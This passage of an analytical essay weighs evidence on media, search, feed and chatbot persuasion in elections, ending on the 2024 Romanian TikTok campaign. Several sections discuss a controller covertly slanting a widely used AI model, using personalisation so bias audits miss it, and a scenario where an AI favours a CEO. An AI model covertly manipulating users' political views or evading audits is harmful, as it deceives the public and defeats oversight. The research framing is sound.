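Backlash matters even more after the election, because a controller needs the losing side to accept the winner. A channel that wins a majority while hardening the minority's opposition makes this less likely. Martin and Yurukoglu's model cannot show backlash because it assumes that people's opinions always move towards the channels they watch, which is another reason to think it overstates what a single owner could achieve. Viewers in the border villages also all received the same signal, whereas an algorithm could show the slanted material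 only to receptive people and might get the gains without the backlash. This is one reason to look at experiments on feeds.

### Why some effects are ten times larger than others

The clearest estimates range from well under 1 point to about 9:

| Case | Estimated effect on the vote | Other sources | Party or candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News arrives, 2000 | 0.3 to 0.7 points for the Republicans | Several national networks and CNN | Long-established party |
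| Early access to Mediaset, 1994 | Around 1 point for Berlusconi's party | Public television | New party, famous founder |
| Digital television arrives, 2008–2012 | 5.5 to 7.5 points against Berlusconi's coalition | Few before the switch, many after | Well-known prime minister |
| Access to NTV, 1999 | About 9 points against Unity | State-controlled television | Party three months old |

The evidence points more strongly to monopoly than to the party's novelty as the explanation for the size of the Russian effect. Novelty could have mattered, because voters had no long-standing loyalty to Unity and knew little about it beyond what they saw on television. But Berlusconi was one of the best-known people in Italy when digital television arrived, and he still lost several points. His party was new in 1994, when early access to Mediaset made a difference of only about a point, although that comparison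 is not quite fair because it concerns entertainment from a decade earlier. In the United States, Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, where the parties and candidates were the same as everywhere else.

Trust matters as well, but few of these studies measure it directly. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that American newspaper endorsements influenced readers more when they were surprising, as when a left-leaning paper backed a Republican. Formal models of rational voters predict this, because readers can discount an endorsement the paper would have given anyway. Fox News fits these models less well. Its slant should have been obvious by 2000, yet DellaVigna and Kaplan found its effect was no smaller in 2004. Some viewers apparently know that a source is biased but do not allow for it enough.

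None of these studies can measure the effect of a message that reaches everyone. If every town in a country receives the same channel, or every citizen consults the same AI system, there is no unexposed group for comparison. These studies may therefore miss the largest effects of media control. But political opponents can respond to a nationwide campaign by buying advertisements or finding other outlets, which would make its total effect smaller than a comparison of towns suggests.

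Dominating the media does not guarantee winning an election. Viktor Orbán's allies owned much of Hungary's press and broadcasting, but he still lost the election of April 2026. The opposition could reach voters online, and after several years of weak growth, Hungarians could judge the economy from their own experience.

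## Randomised experiments on framing, search rankings and feeds

A natural experiment can show that a channel changed votes, but not which part of its coverage was responsible. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to see different material. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the material. The usual drawback is that participants see less material, for a shorter time, than people in a country with slanted media.

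### Framing, agenda setting and priming

Suppose a leader handled a flood well but let unemployment rise. Journalists could help that leader without saying anything false. They could change how viewers see the flood by presenting it as a story of rescue rather than of neglected flood defences (framing). They could also cover floods so often that viewers came to see disasters as one of the country's main problems (agenda setting). Viewers might then give disasters more weight when they judged the leader (priming).

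In *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) showed volunteers edited recordings of the evening news over several days. Some groups saw extra stories about one problem, such as weaknesses in America's defences, and came to think that problem more important, an effect called agenda setting. Problems that featured prominently in the news also counted for more in viewers' assessments of the president's performance, an effect called priming.

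Priming can change a leader's rating a lot even if nobody changes their mind about what the leader has done. Say voters give the leader in the flood example 80 out of 100 for handling disasters and 30 for the economy. If they weigh the two equally, the overall rating is 55. If disasters come to count for 80% of the judgement, the rating rises to 70. A similar shift may have lost Pierre Poilievre votes in Canada in 2025, when the American threat drew attention away from housing.

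A controller could therefore choose the issue to suit the figure. Keeping quiet about the figure's weak points may also help. According to the publisher's description of Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters*, the book that grew out of these experiments, issues the news ignores lose credibility with viewers. Silence probably works better for border security than for unemployment or prices, which people notice without television.

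*Messages received*, an article on the political effects of media exposure, describes laboratory work of this kind as the most convincing evidence available, but says it has limited external validity, meaning that the results may not carry over to ordinary life. The volunteers watched what the researchers gave them, whereas at home they could have changed the channel or heard a neighbour disagree.

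### What happens when someone answers back

Early framing experiments mostly gave people one side of an argument. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also gave people both. In one experiment, on a proposal to limit a city's growth, the strong argument in favour was that it would preserve open space, and the strong argument against was its economic cost. Each argument moved opinion when people read it alone, but when they read both, the effects largely cancelled out and people tended to take the side that fitted values they already held. Repeating a weak argument did not make it prevail over a strong one.

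In a later study of the same kind, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave too much weight to the last message they heard, because the effect of the first had faded.

A controller without rivals has an advantage because its strong frames go unanswered. Sheer volume doesn't create this advantage, and a monopoly will not make a weak frame strong. The advantage also seems to need constant upkeep. The second study suggests that if a rival's message reached the public in the last week before an election, it might count for more than months of earlier coverage.

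### Forty-nine field experiments on campaigning

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) provides the strongest reason to doubt that elites can easily manipulate voters. It combines 40 existing studies of American campaigns with nine new experiments. In a typical study, a real campaign wrote to, phoned or visited a random selection of the voters it wanted to persuade, and researchers later compared them with voters it had not contacted.

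Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. The existing studies gave these averages:

| Type of contact | Average effect on support (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of the vote | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
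| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row means that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it reaches, and at best about one in 175. Face-to-face contact ought to work best, but there were few precise studies of it, so Kalla and Broockman ran their own with Working America, a large canvassing organisation. Canvassers had a political conversation with some voters and an unrelated one with others. Adding these studies increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold, but the average effect close to a general election was only 0.58 points, with an interval that includes zero.

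Incompetent canvassing is not the explanation, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. In Ohio in August 2016 it raised support for a Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the gain had vanished by election day. Kalla and Broockman think that voters in a general election have already heard both sides' arguments, and that most of them choose by party, which they can't do in a primary because the candidates share one. Consistent with this explanation, leaflets that the canvassers left behind in North Carolina had a clear effect only in a non-partisan race for the state's Supreme Court.

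The evidence for an effect in primaries is weaker than the evidence for no effect in general elections, because the interval for primaries includes zero. The ballot-measure estimate is firmer, though 12 of its 23 results come from a single study of campaign letters.

Campaigns did sometimes win votes close to a general election, when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to find voters who might care. Working America used its early experiments to find persuadable groups, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting would have, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners. That figure rests on weaker comparisons than the randomised experiments, and Kalla and Broockman warn that such exceptions could be flukes. But an organisation that could test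 thousands of messages on thousands of small groups would be well placed to find more such exceptions.

A controller who only advertised a party's nominee would probably be wasting money. The same effort might do more in the primary, where it could help the chosen figure win the nomination. The party label would then bring in most of the party's voters. The primary is also where *The Apprentice* seems to have helped Donald Trump.

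This benchmark's near-zero average is good evidence about persuasion only when voters also hear competing messages. Each experiment measured the effect of one more letter or visit on top of everything else a voter had heard. Kalla and Broockman say their evidence does not cover a candidate's qualities or positions, or the effect of better media coverage. A staged crisis would change what voters thought of a candidate's abilities, and control of the news would remove the competing messages that seem to make campaign contact useless.

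### Who comes first in the search results

A search engine can favour a candidate just by choosing which pages come first. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

Epstein and Robertson asked participants to read short descriptions of two candidates, say whom they preferred, and then research both for up to about 15 minutes on an imitation search engine. Everyone could open the same real web pages, but the order varied by group. One group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the opponent first, and a control group saw a mixture. Participants then chose again. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or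 more, and that placing one opposing page near the top could keep people from noticing the bias.

The 20% is the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured candidate. If 50 out of 100 undecided voters lean towards a candidate, a 20% shift raises that number to 60. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided and all of them rely on the rankings, the candidate's national share rises by 1 point. That would decide a close election but not most others.

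The setting favoured a large effect. In the American experiments, people judged candidates for prime minister of Australia. Most of them knew nothing about the candidates, and they had no other source of information. The Indian experiment was more realistic because it used real voters during the 2014 national election, and the average shift there was smaller. But even those voters stated their choice in a survey shortly after searching, and nobody knows how many kept to it when they voted. According to Kalla and Broockman, early persuasion of this sort usually fades.

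Later studies disagree about why rankings work. Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and found a shift of 39%, close to the 37% in their earlier American online study. A warning about the bias cut the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14%. Alternating the results between the candidates removed it. But in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Tim Draws and colleagues gave people balanced sets of results on debated topics, and attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order of the pages. Further analysis suggested that people adopt the majority view among the pages they read. If so, whoever controls the ranking would have to push opposing pages so far down that people did not open them, which is easier when there are many pages.

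The experiments show what a biased search engine could do, and not that any search engine has done it.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Unlike a search engine, a social media feed shows people posts without a query. Most platforms use an algorithm to choose and order the posts each user sees. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

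Academics working with Meta ran the first very large experiments during the 2020 American election. They switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) found no detectable change in their political attitudes or in polarisation. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, did not detectably change attitudes either.

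This evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on people's politics looks weaker now than it did at first. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the researchers may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of the algorithm. Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since raised a larger doubt.

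### Two experiments on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed participants' X feeds without the company's cooperation. *Science* published the study in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A large language model picked out political posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

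The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with altered feeds for the last seven, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

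The evidence is a little fragile, because both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the warming). The researchers did not test whether the change lasted beyond the day after the experiment, and they measured feelings about a party, not support for any leader. For a controller, the result is most relevant to acceptance by the losing side, because hiding angry posts seems to reduce hostility a little. An honest government, or a platform that wanted calmer users, could use the same technique.

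Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's actual feed. They recruited active American users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

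Switching it on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

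Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who had just switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, so they would keep seeing those activists' posts even after switching back to the chronological feed. That could explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect, since they only removed the algorithm for people who had already used it for years.

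Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed, a minority who had deliberately avoided the algorithm, react differently to what the algorithm shows them. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality. The effects of switching the algorithm on were also estimated from only about 1,200 people.

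The two studies of X seem to disagree about hostility between parties, which changed in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment but not in the other. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues selected posts specifically for their hostility, while X's algorithm changed the general mix of posts. Someone who controlled a feed and chose posts for a purpose might therefore produce effects that an ordinary commercial algorithm does not.

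Of these findings, the one on Zelensky bears most directly on the reputation of a chosen figure. Within seven weeks, a feed lowered his standing among people who mostly could not judge him from experience. But Americans don't vote for Zelensky, and the feed seems to have persuaded mainly Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Party identification did not change. A University of St.Gallen page about the study suggests that views on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. In a general election, party labels could still outweigh such a change in opinion, as they seem to in the campaign experiments.

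### One person's feed and everyone's

All these feed experiments changed what a small number of people saw while everyone else's feed stayed the same. A controller who ran a platform would change everyone's feed, and the effect could be much larger or much smaller than the experiments measured.

The effect of a slanted feed on a whole electorate could be larger than an experiment measures, because people influence one another. Suppose the feed moves a person 2 points towards a candidate, and that people also move half as far as their friends do on average. In an experiment the friends don't move, so the researchers measure 2 points. If everyone gets the slanted feed, the friends move too, and the total is 4 points (2 from the feed and half of 4 from friends). Facebook found a large effect of this sort on turnout. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, it showed about 60 million Americans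 a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already done so. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. But deciding to vote may spread more easily between friends than a change of allegiance.

If X pushed hostile posts down for every user, the people who write them would lose their audience and might write something else or leave. Politicians and journalists who watch the platform to see what the public cares about would react to a different picture of public concerns. A figure who seemed popular in every feed would also benefit because people want to act as others do.

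The effect of controlling a whole platform could be smaller than these experiments suggest, because opponents would respond. They can answer a nationwide broadcast, but not a message that only a few hundred anonymous volunteers have seen. Kalla and Broockman consider the lack of such responses a strength of their experiments, because it shows that campaign contact fails by itself and not because the other side cancels it out. But it is a serious gap for anyone trying to predict what control of a whole platform would do.

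A platform could measure more of a feed's effect by changing the feed for everyone in some cities and for nobody in others. This would capture the influence of friends and neighbours, but not the response of national politicians. Researchers using a browser extension can't run this experiment because they would need to recruit most of a city. The platform's owner could run it, but would have no obligation to publish the result.

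## Randomised experiments on persuasion by AI

Unlike a feed, which can only rearrange what other people have posted, a chatbot can write a new argument for each voter and answer objections, as a canvasser does. It can also talk to millions of people at once. In experiments, such conversations change opinions far more than ordinary campaign contact does. But the participants had usually signed up for a paid study, and most voters have no such reason to discuss politics with a chatbot.

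### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with about 6,500 people. Three concerned national elections, in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. The fourth concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging a few messages with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned which side the AI took. The American election experiment had about 2,300 participants, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. They wrote down the reasons for their preference, which the AI received, and then chatted with it for about six minutes.

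In the United States the AI shifted preferences by about 2.9 points on average. Donald Trump's supporters moved about 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after discussing policy with a pro-Harris AI. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. Roughly a third of the American effect remained about 41 days later.

Americans had known Trump for decades, which probably left less room for persuasion. Canada and Poland each had a leading candidate who had never held elected office before that year, so a controller promoting an unfamiliar figure might expect a larger effect. Three countries are too few to show that familiarity explains the difference.

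The AI persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. When the researchers told it not to use them, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Taking away its information about the individual voter made no significant difference. This counts against Kastner's argument that tailoring each nudge to its recipient would make a superintelligent campaign more effective. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. But the AIs in such experiments knew only a few facts about each person, much less than an assistant that had read someone's messages for years would know.

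### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

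A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Personalisation added about 0.4 points. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points.

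Training a system specifically to persuade could add more than that. The researchers had a model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model predicted which would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A controller would therefore not need to own a leading AI company, and if such a company refused to let its models campaign, that would not stop someone with a model of their own.

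The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

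The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce more claims may run out of good ones and start producing false ones.

Still, AI can persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could raise their belief substantially as well as lower it. If someone had secretly caused the power cuts in the imagined election, an AI could probably convince some voters that a rival had done it. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue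 for a conspiracy theory. But whoever runs the model controls its instructions and whether it refuses, and corrections require someone who knows the truth.

### Against champion debaters

Some of the same researchers also tested AI against skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, comprising 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuaders argued about British policy issues, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human experts had time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

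| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage disappeared. Without limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 under human limits. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader made inaccurate claims.

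Written conversation favours a fast writer, so the result does not show that AI would beat a good politician at a public meeting. The AI also persuaded people to give away money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

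Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Any lasting effect from a chat of about 14 minutes is notable, but a controller would have to time the conversations close to an election or keep repeating them.

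If both candidates used equally good AI, their efforts might largely cancel out, as opposing frames did in Chong and Druckman's experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the company supplying the AI could still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for, much as Agent-5 favours the CEO in Kastner's scenario.

### Issues, candidates and votes

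The largest effects are on people's views of policies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Earlier models had done no better than campaign advertisements. Telling a model to use information did not always make it more persuasive, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

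Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages about policy issues increased support for candidates who shared the views the messages promoted. Whoever controls an AI could therefore promote a candidate without having the AI name them. But voters also weigh other issues, party and character, so a large shift in opinion on one policy should produce a much smaller shift in support for a candidate.

People can also feel differently about a candidate without changing their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support will probably vote as before. Lin and colleagues found that voting intentions shifted as well as preferences, but an intention stated minutes after a conversation may not last until election day. Ballots are secret, so researchers cannot check how each participant voted.

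Petition experiments provide some evidence that AI can persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. But the versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. Providing information was the most effective way to change opinions, but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign.

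Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. AI may therefore be better at getting a figure's existing supporters to vote than its effect on opinions suggests, though going to a polling station takes more effort than signing a petition.

None of these experiments measures legitimacy, which depends partly on whether the losing side accepts the result. The closest evidence comes from Argyle and colleagues, who found that AI messages could moderate some people's opinions but had weaker and less consistent effects on their willingness to treat political opponents with democratic respect. Someone who controls a chatbot might therefore use it to win people over on a policy without making them any readier to accept the other side's leader.

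### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In nearly all these experiments the AI argued openly. A secret plan would need the AI to influence people without their noticing, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- one used a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
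- another used an unmodified chatbot;
- the rest used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could bring up economic policy only when the conversation allowed it, and people who use a chatbot for recipes, emails and homework may hardly mention the subject in two months. It also had to be discreet, whereas the AIs that beat debaters did so by presenting many facts. Doing the same in answer to an unrelated question would soon have exposed the attempt to persuade. We cannot tell from the difference between the groups which of these obstacles mattered more.

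The gap might be smaller over a longer period, because much of the 21 points would probably fade while a covert chatbot could keep persuading people. If the 21 points faded as the AI's effect did in the debater study, about 3 would be left after ten months. But an effect of 1 point is hard to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

Another experiment suggests that a slight slant does little. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models told to argue for a side with models that had only their ordinary political lean. The instructed models persuaded people, but the ordinary lean had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

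Writing assistants may be an exception. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one answer were more likely to argue for it, and their opinions in a later survey had also moved towards it. People may be readier to believe an argument they have just written themselves. But the researchers set the topic, so the assistant's influence didn't depend on people choosing to write about it. Few participants probably had a firm opinion on the question, so the effect on a vote for president could be much smaller.

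### Which secret does a controller need to keep?

Kastner's Agent-5 relies on nudges too small for people to notice. The eight-week experiment is the best evidence so far that such nudges are weak, at least when they come from a present-day chatbot. A controller who wanted the larger effect would have to argue openly. Users could then save the conversations, journalists could publish them and opponents could rebut them.

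But the controller can be open about some things and still persuade people. In an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and they still changed their minds (Nature Asia, 2025).

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the AI was biased against the person's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. People who saw the message argued back more and were less receptive.

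A controller could therefore run an openly partisan chatbot and hide only who was behind it, much as a front figure hides who makes the decisions. The difficulty would be getting people to use it. The controller could instead slant an assistant that many people already use, but present evidence suggests this would have little effect on each user.

Personalisation could make such a slant harder to catch. Researchers who check chatbots for political bias usually ignore what the chatbot remembers about each user, so an assistant that favoured a figure only when talking to receptive people might pass their tests. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a trial of a method that could detect this. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers had 160 American users ask ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, with its memory on and then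 off.

### From conversations to election results

Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers arrange for everyone to receive the message. To estimate a message's effect on an election, researchers have to multiply the share of people who receive it by the share of recipients who accept it.

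Suppose a country has 10 million voters, 5% of them talk with a persuasive AI, and 3% of those switch to the candidate it promotes. That gives 500,000 conversations and 15,000 switched votes, or 0.15% of all voters. If all 15,000 come from the main rival, the gap between the two narrows by 30,000 votes, because the rival loses each vote the candidate gains.

Now suppose the figure trails by 48% to 52%, which is not an especially close result. The gap is 400,000 votes, so the figure needs slightly more than 200,000 people to switch:

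| Share of voters who hold a conversation | Share of those who switch | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 3% | about 2,700 |
| 5% | 3% | 15,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 50,000 |
| 5% | 40% | 200,000 |
| 67% | 3% | about 200,000 |

Either the AI would have to convert 40% of the people it talked to, or two-thirds of the electorate would have to talk to it. No experiment suggests that a single conversation could change 40% of votes for a national leader. Participation therefore has more room to grow than the conversion rate, but it starts very low. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a report in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, which is the source of the 0.9% in the table.

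These totals would shrink further if the effect faded before the election. If the conversations took place six weeks earlier and a third of the effect remained by election day, the 15,000 votes would become 5,000.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of recruiting participants, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At those prices, persuading 200,000 voters would cost about $10 million to $15 million. But the estimate is based on changes in policy opinions, which are easier to produce than changes in votes. The researchers also thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because an advertisement can interrupt people who never asked to see it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported before the midterms that American campaigns had begun to try AI in text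 messages, sometimes for persuasion.

The owner of a popular assistant could reach far more people. If 60% of voters use the assistant and covert argument changes the votes of 1% of them, that moves 60,000 votes, four times as many as the open conversations in the first example. This would erase a lead of 1.2 points without anyone having agreed to discuss politics. The estimate is generous because it assumes that votes move as easily as opinions on one economic policy and that the 1-point effect is real. Even so, a weak influence could change more votes than a strong one if it reaches many more people.

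Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, we should already see its effects, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone is using AI to shift elections by several points. But nobody could detect an effect of 0.15%, or even 0.6%, in an election result, because results ordinarily change by much more than that from one election to the next.

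### The assistant people trust

No experiment has tested what someone who controls a widely used assistant might do with it over several years. In most studies, people talk to an unfamiliar AI for a few minutes and never use it again. Eight weeks is much longer, but still short compared with the time people may spend with an assistant that manages their calendar, helps with their medical worries and is usually right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, and their persuaders were all strangers to the participants.

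People might come to trust an assistant that had been right about everything else and stop checking its political claims, or they might know its habits well enough to notice a change. Researchers have begun to follow people through longer periods of chatbot use. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a long-term trial of chatbots that seek a relationship with the user, but the trial measured wellbeing and how much people liked the chatbot, not political opinions.

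A long trial would also raise ethical problems. Velez and colleagues changed opinions about one economic policy, but it would be hard to justify an experiment in which an assistant covertly promoted a real candidate to thousands of people for two years. An assistant's owner could run such an experiment without telling anybody.

### Ministers, legislators and party leaders

The experiments also provide little evidence about persuading the people whose consent a controller might need most. The participants were mainly members of the public. But Kastner's CEO also needs the president and Congress to give way, and Vladimir Putin owed his appointment as prime minister to Boris Yeltsin's circle, not voters.

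Officials may be harder to persuade than survey participants. They know more about the issues, have advisers and rivals who will challenge a bad argument, and can lose their careers by backing the wrong person. But if they used AI every day to summarise papers and draft speeches, it could influence them without arguing for anything, by leaving a candidate off a shortlist or describing a rival's plan badly.

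A small effect could also decide a leadership vote. Suppose 200 legislators are electing a party leader, all of them use the same assistant, and the chosen figure is behind by 96 to 104. If the assistant persuaded six of them (3%) to switch, the figure would win by 102 to 98. Researchers could not easily measure an effect of that size, because there are so few legislators and they would be unlikely to volunteer.

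## AI and coordinated promotion in elections since 2024

Experiments that measure persuasion cannot show whether anyone has used it to bring an obscure politician to power. The closest recent case is the Romanian presidential election of November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an agronomist with no party backing, won the first round after campaigning almost entirely online.

### How Georgescu became visible

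Georgescu had held a United Nations post and had once belonged to AUR, a nationalist party, but most Romanians knew little about him. Polls gave him less than 1% four weeks before the vote and 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, according to *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online. On 24 November he won 22.94%, or 2.12 million votes. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, came second with 19.18%, only 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign.

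His main platform was TikTok, which has almost 9 million users in a country of 19 million people. His followers and views there tripled in the two weeks before the vote, and videos with his name as a hashtag drew 73.2 million views in seven days.

VIGINUM attributes much of this rise to coordinated accounts that posted his name and slogans in huge numbers, mostly as comments under popular videos and other candidates' posts. Organisers on Telegram and Discord gave volunteers material and told them what to write. TikTok's recommendation algorithm apparently classified the activity as a growing trend and showed his videos to people who had been watching other content.

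Someone also paid more than a hundred TikTok creators, with over 8 million followers between them, to post videos about the election. The payments went through an online marketplace, at a rate of about €78 for an account with 20,000 followers. Following a script, the creators urged people to vote and described an "ideal candidate" without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name, so viewers who had just heard someone they trusted describe a good president saw what looked like a crowd agreeing that it should be him. VIGINUM thinks the creators did not know what they were taking part in.

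### Proof, charges and suspicion

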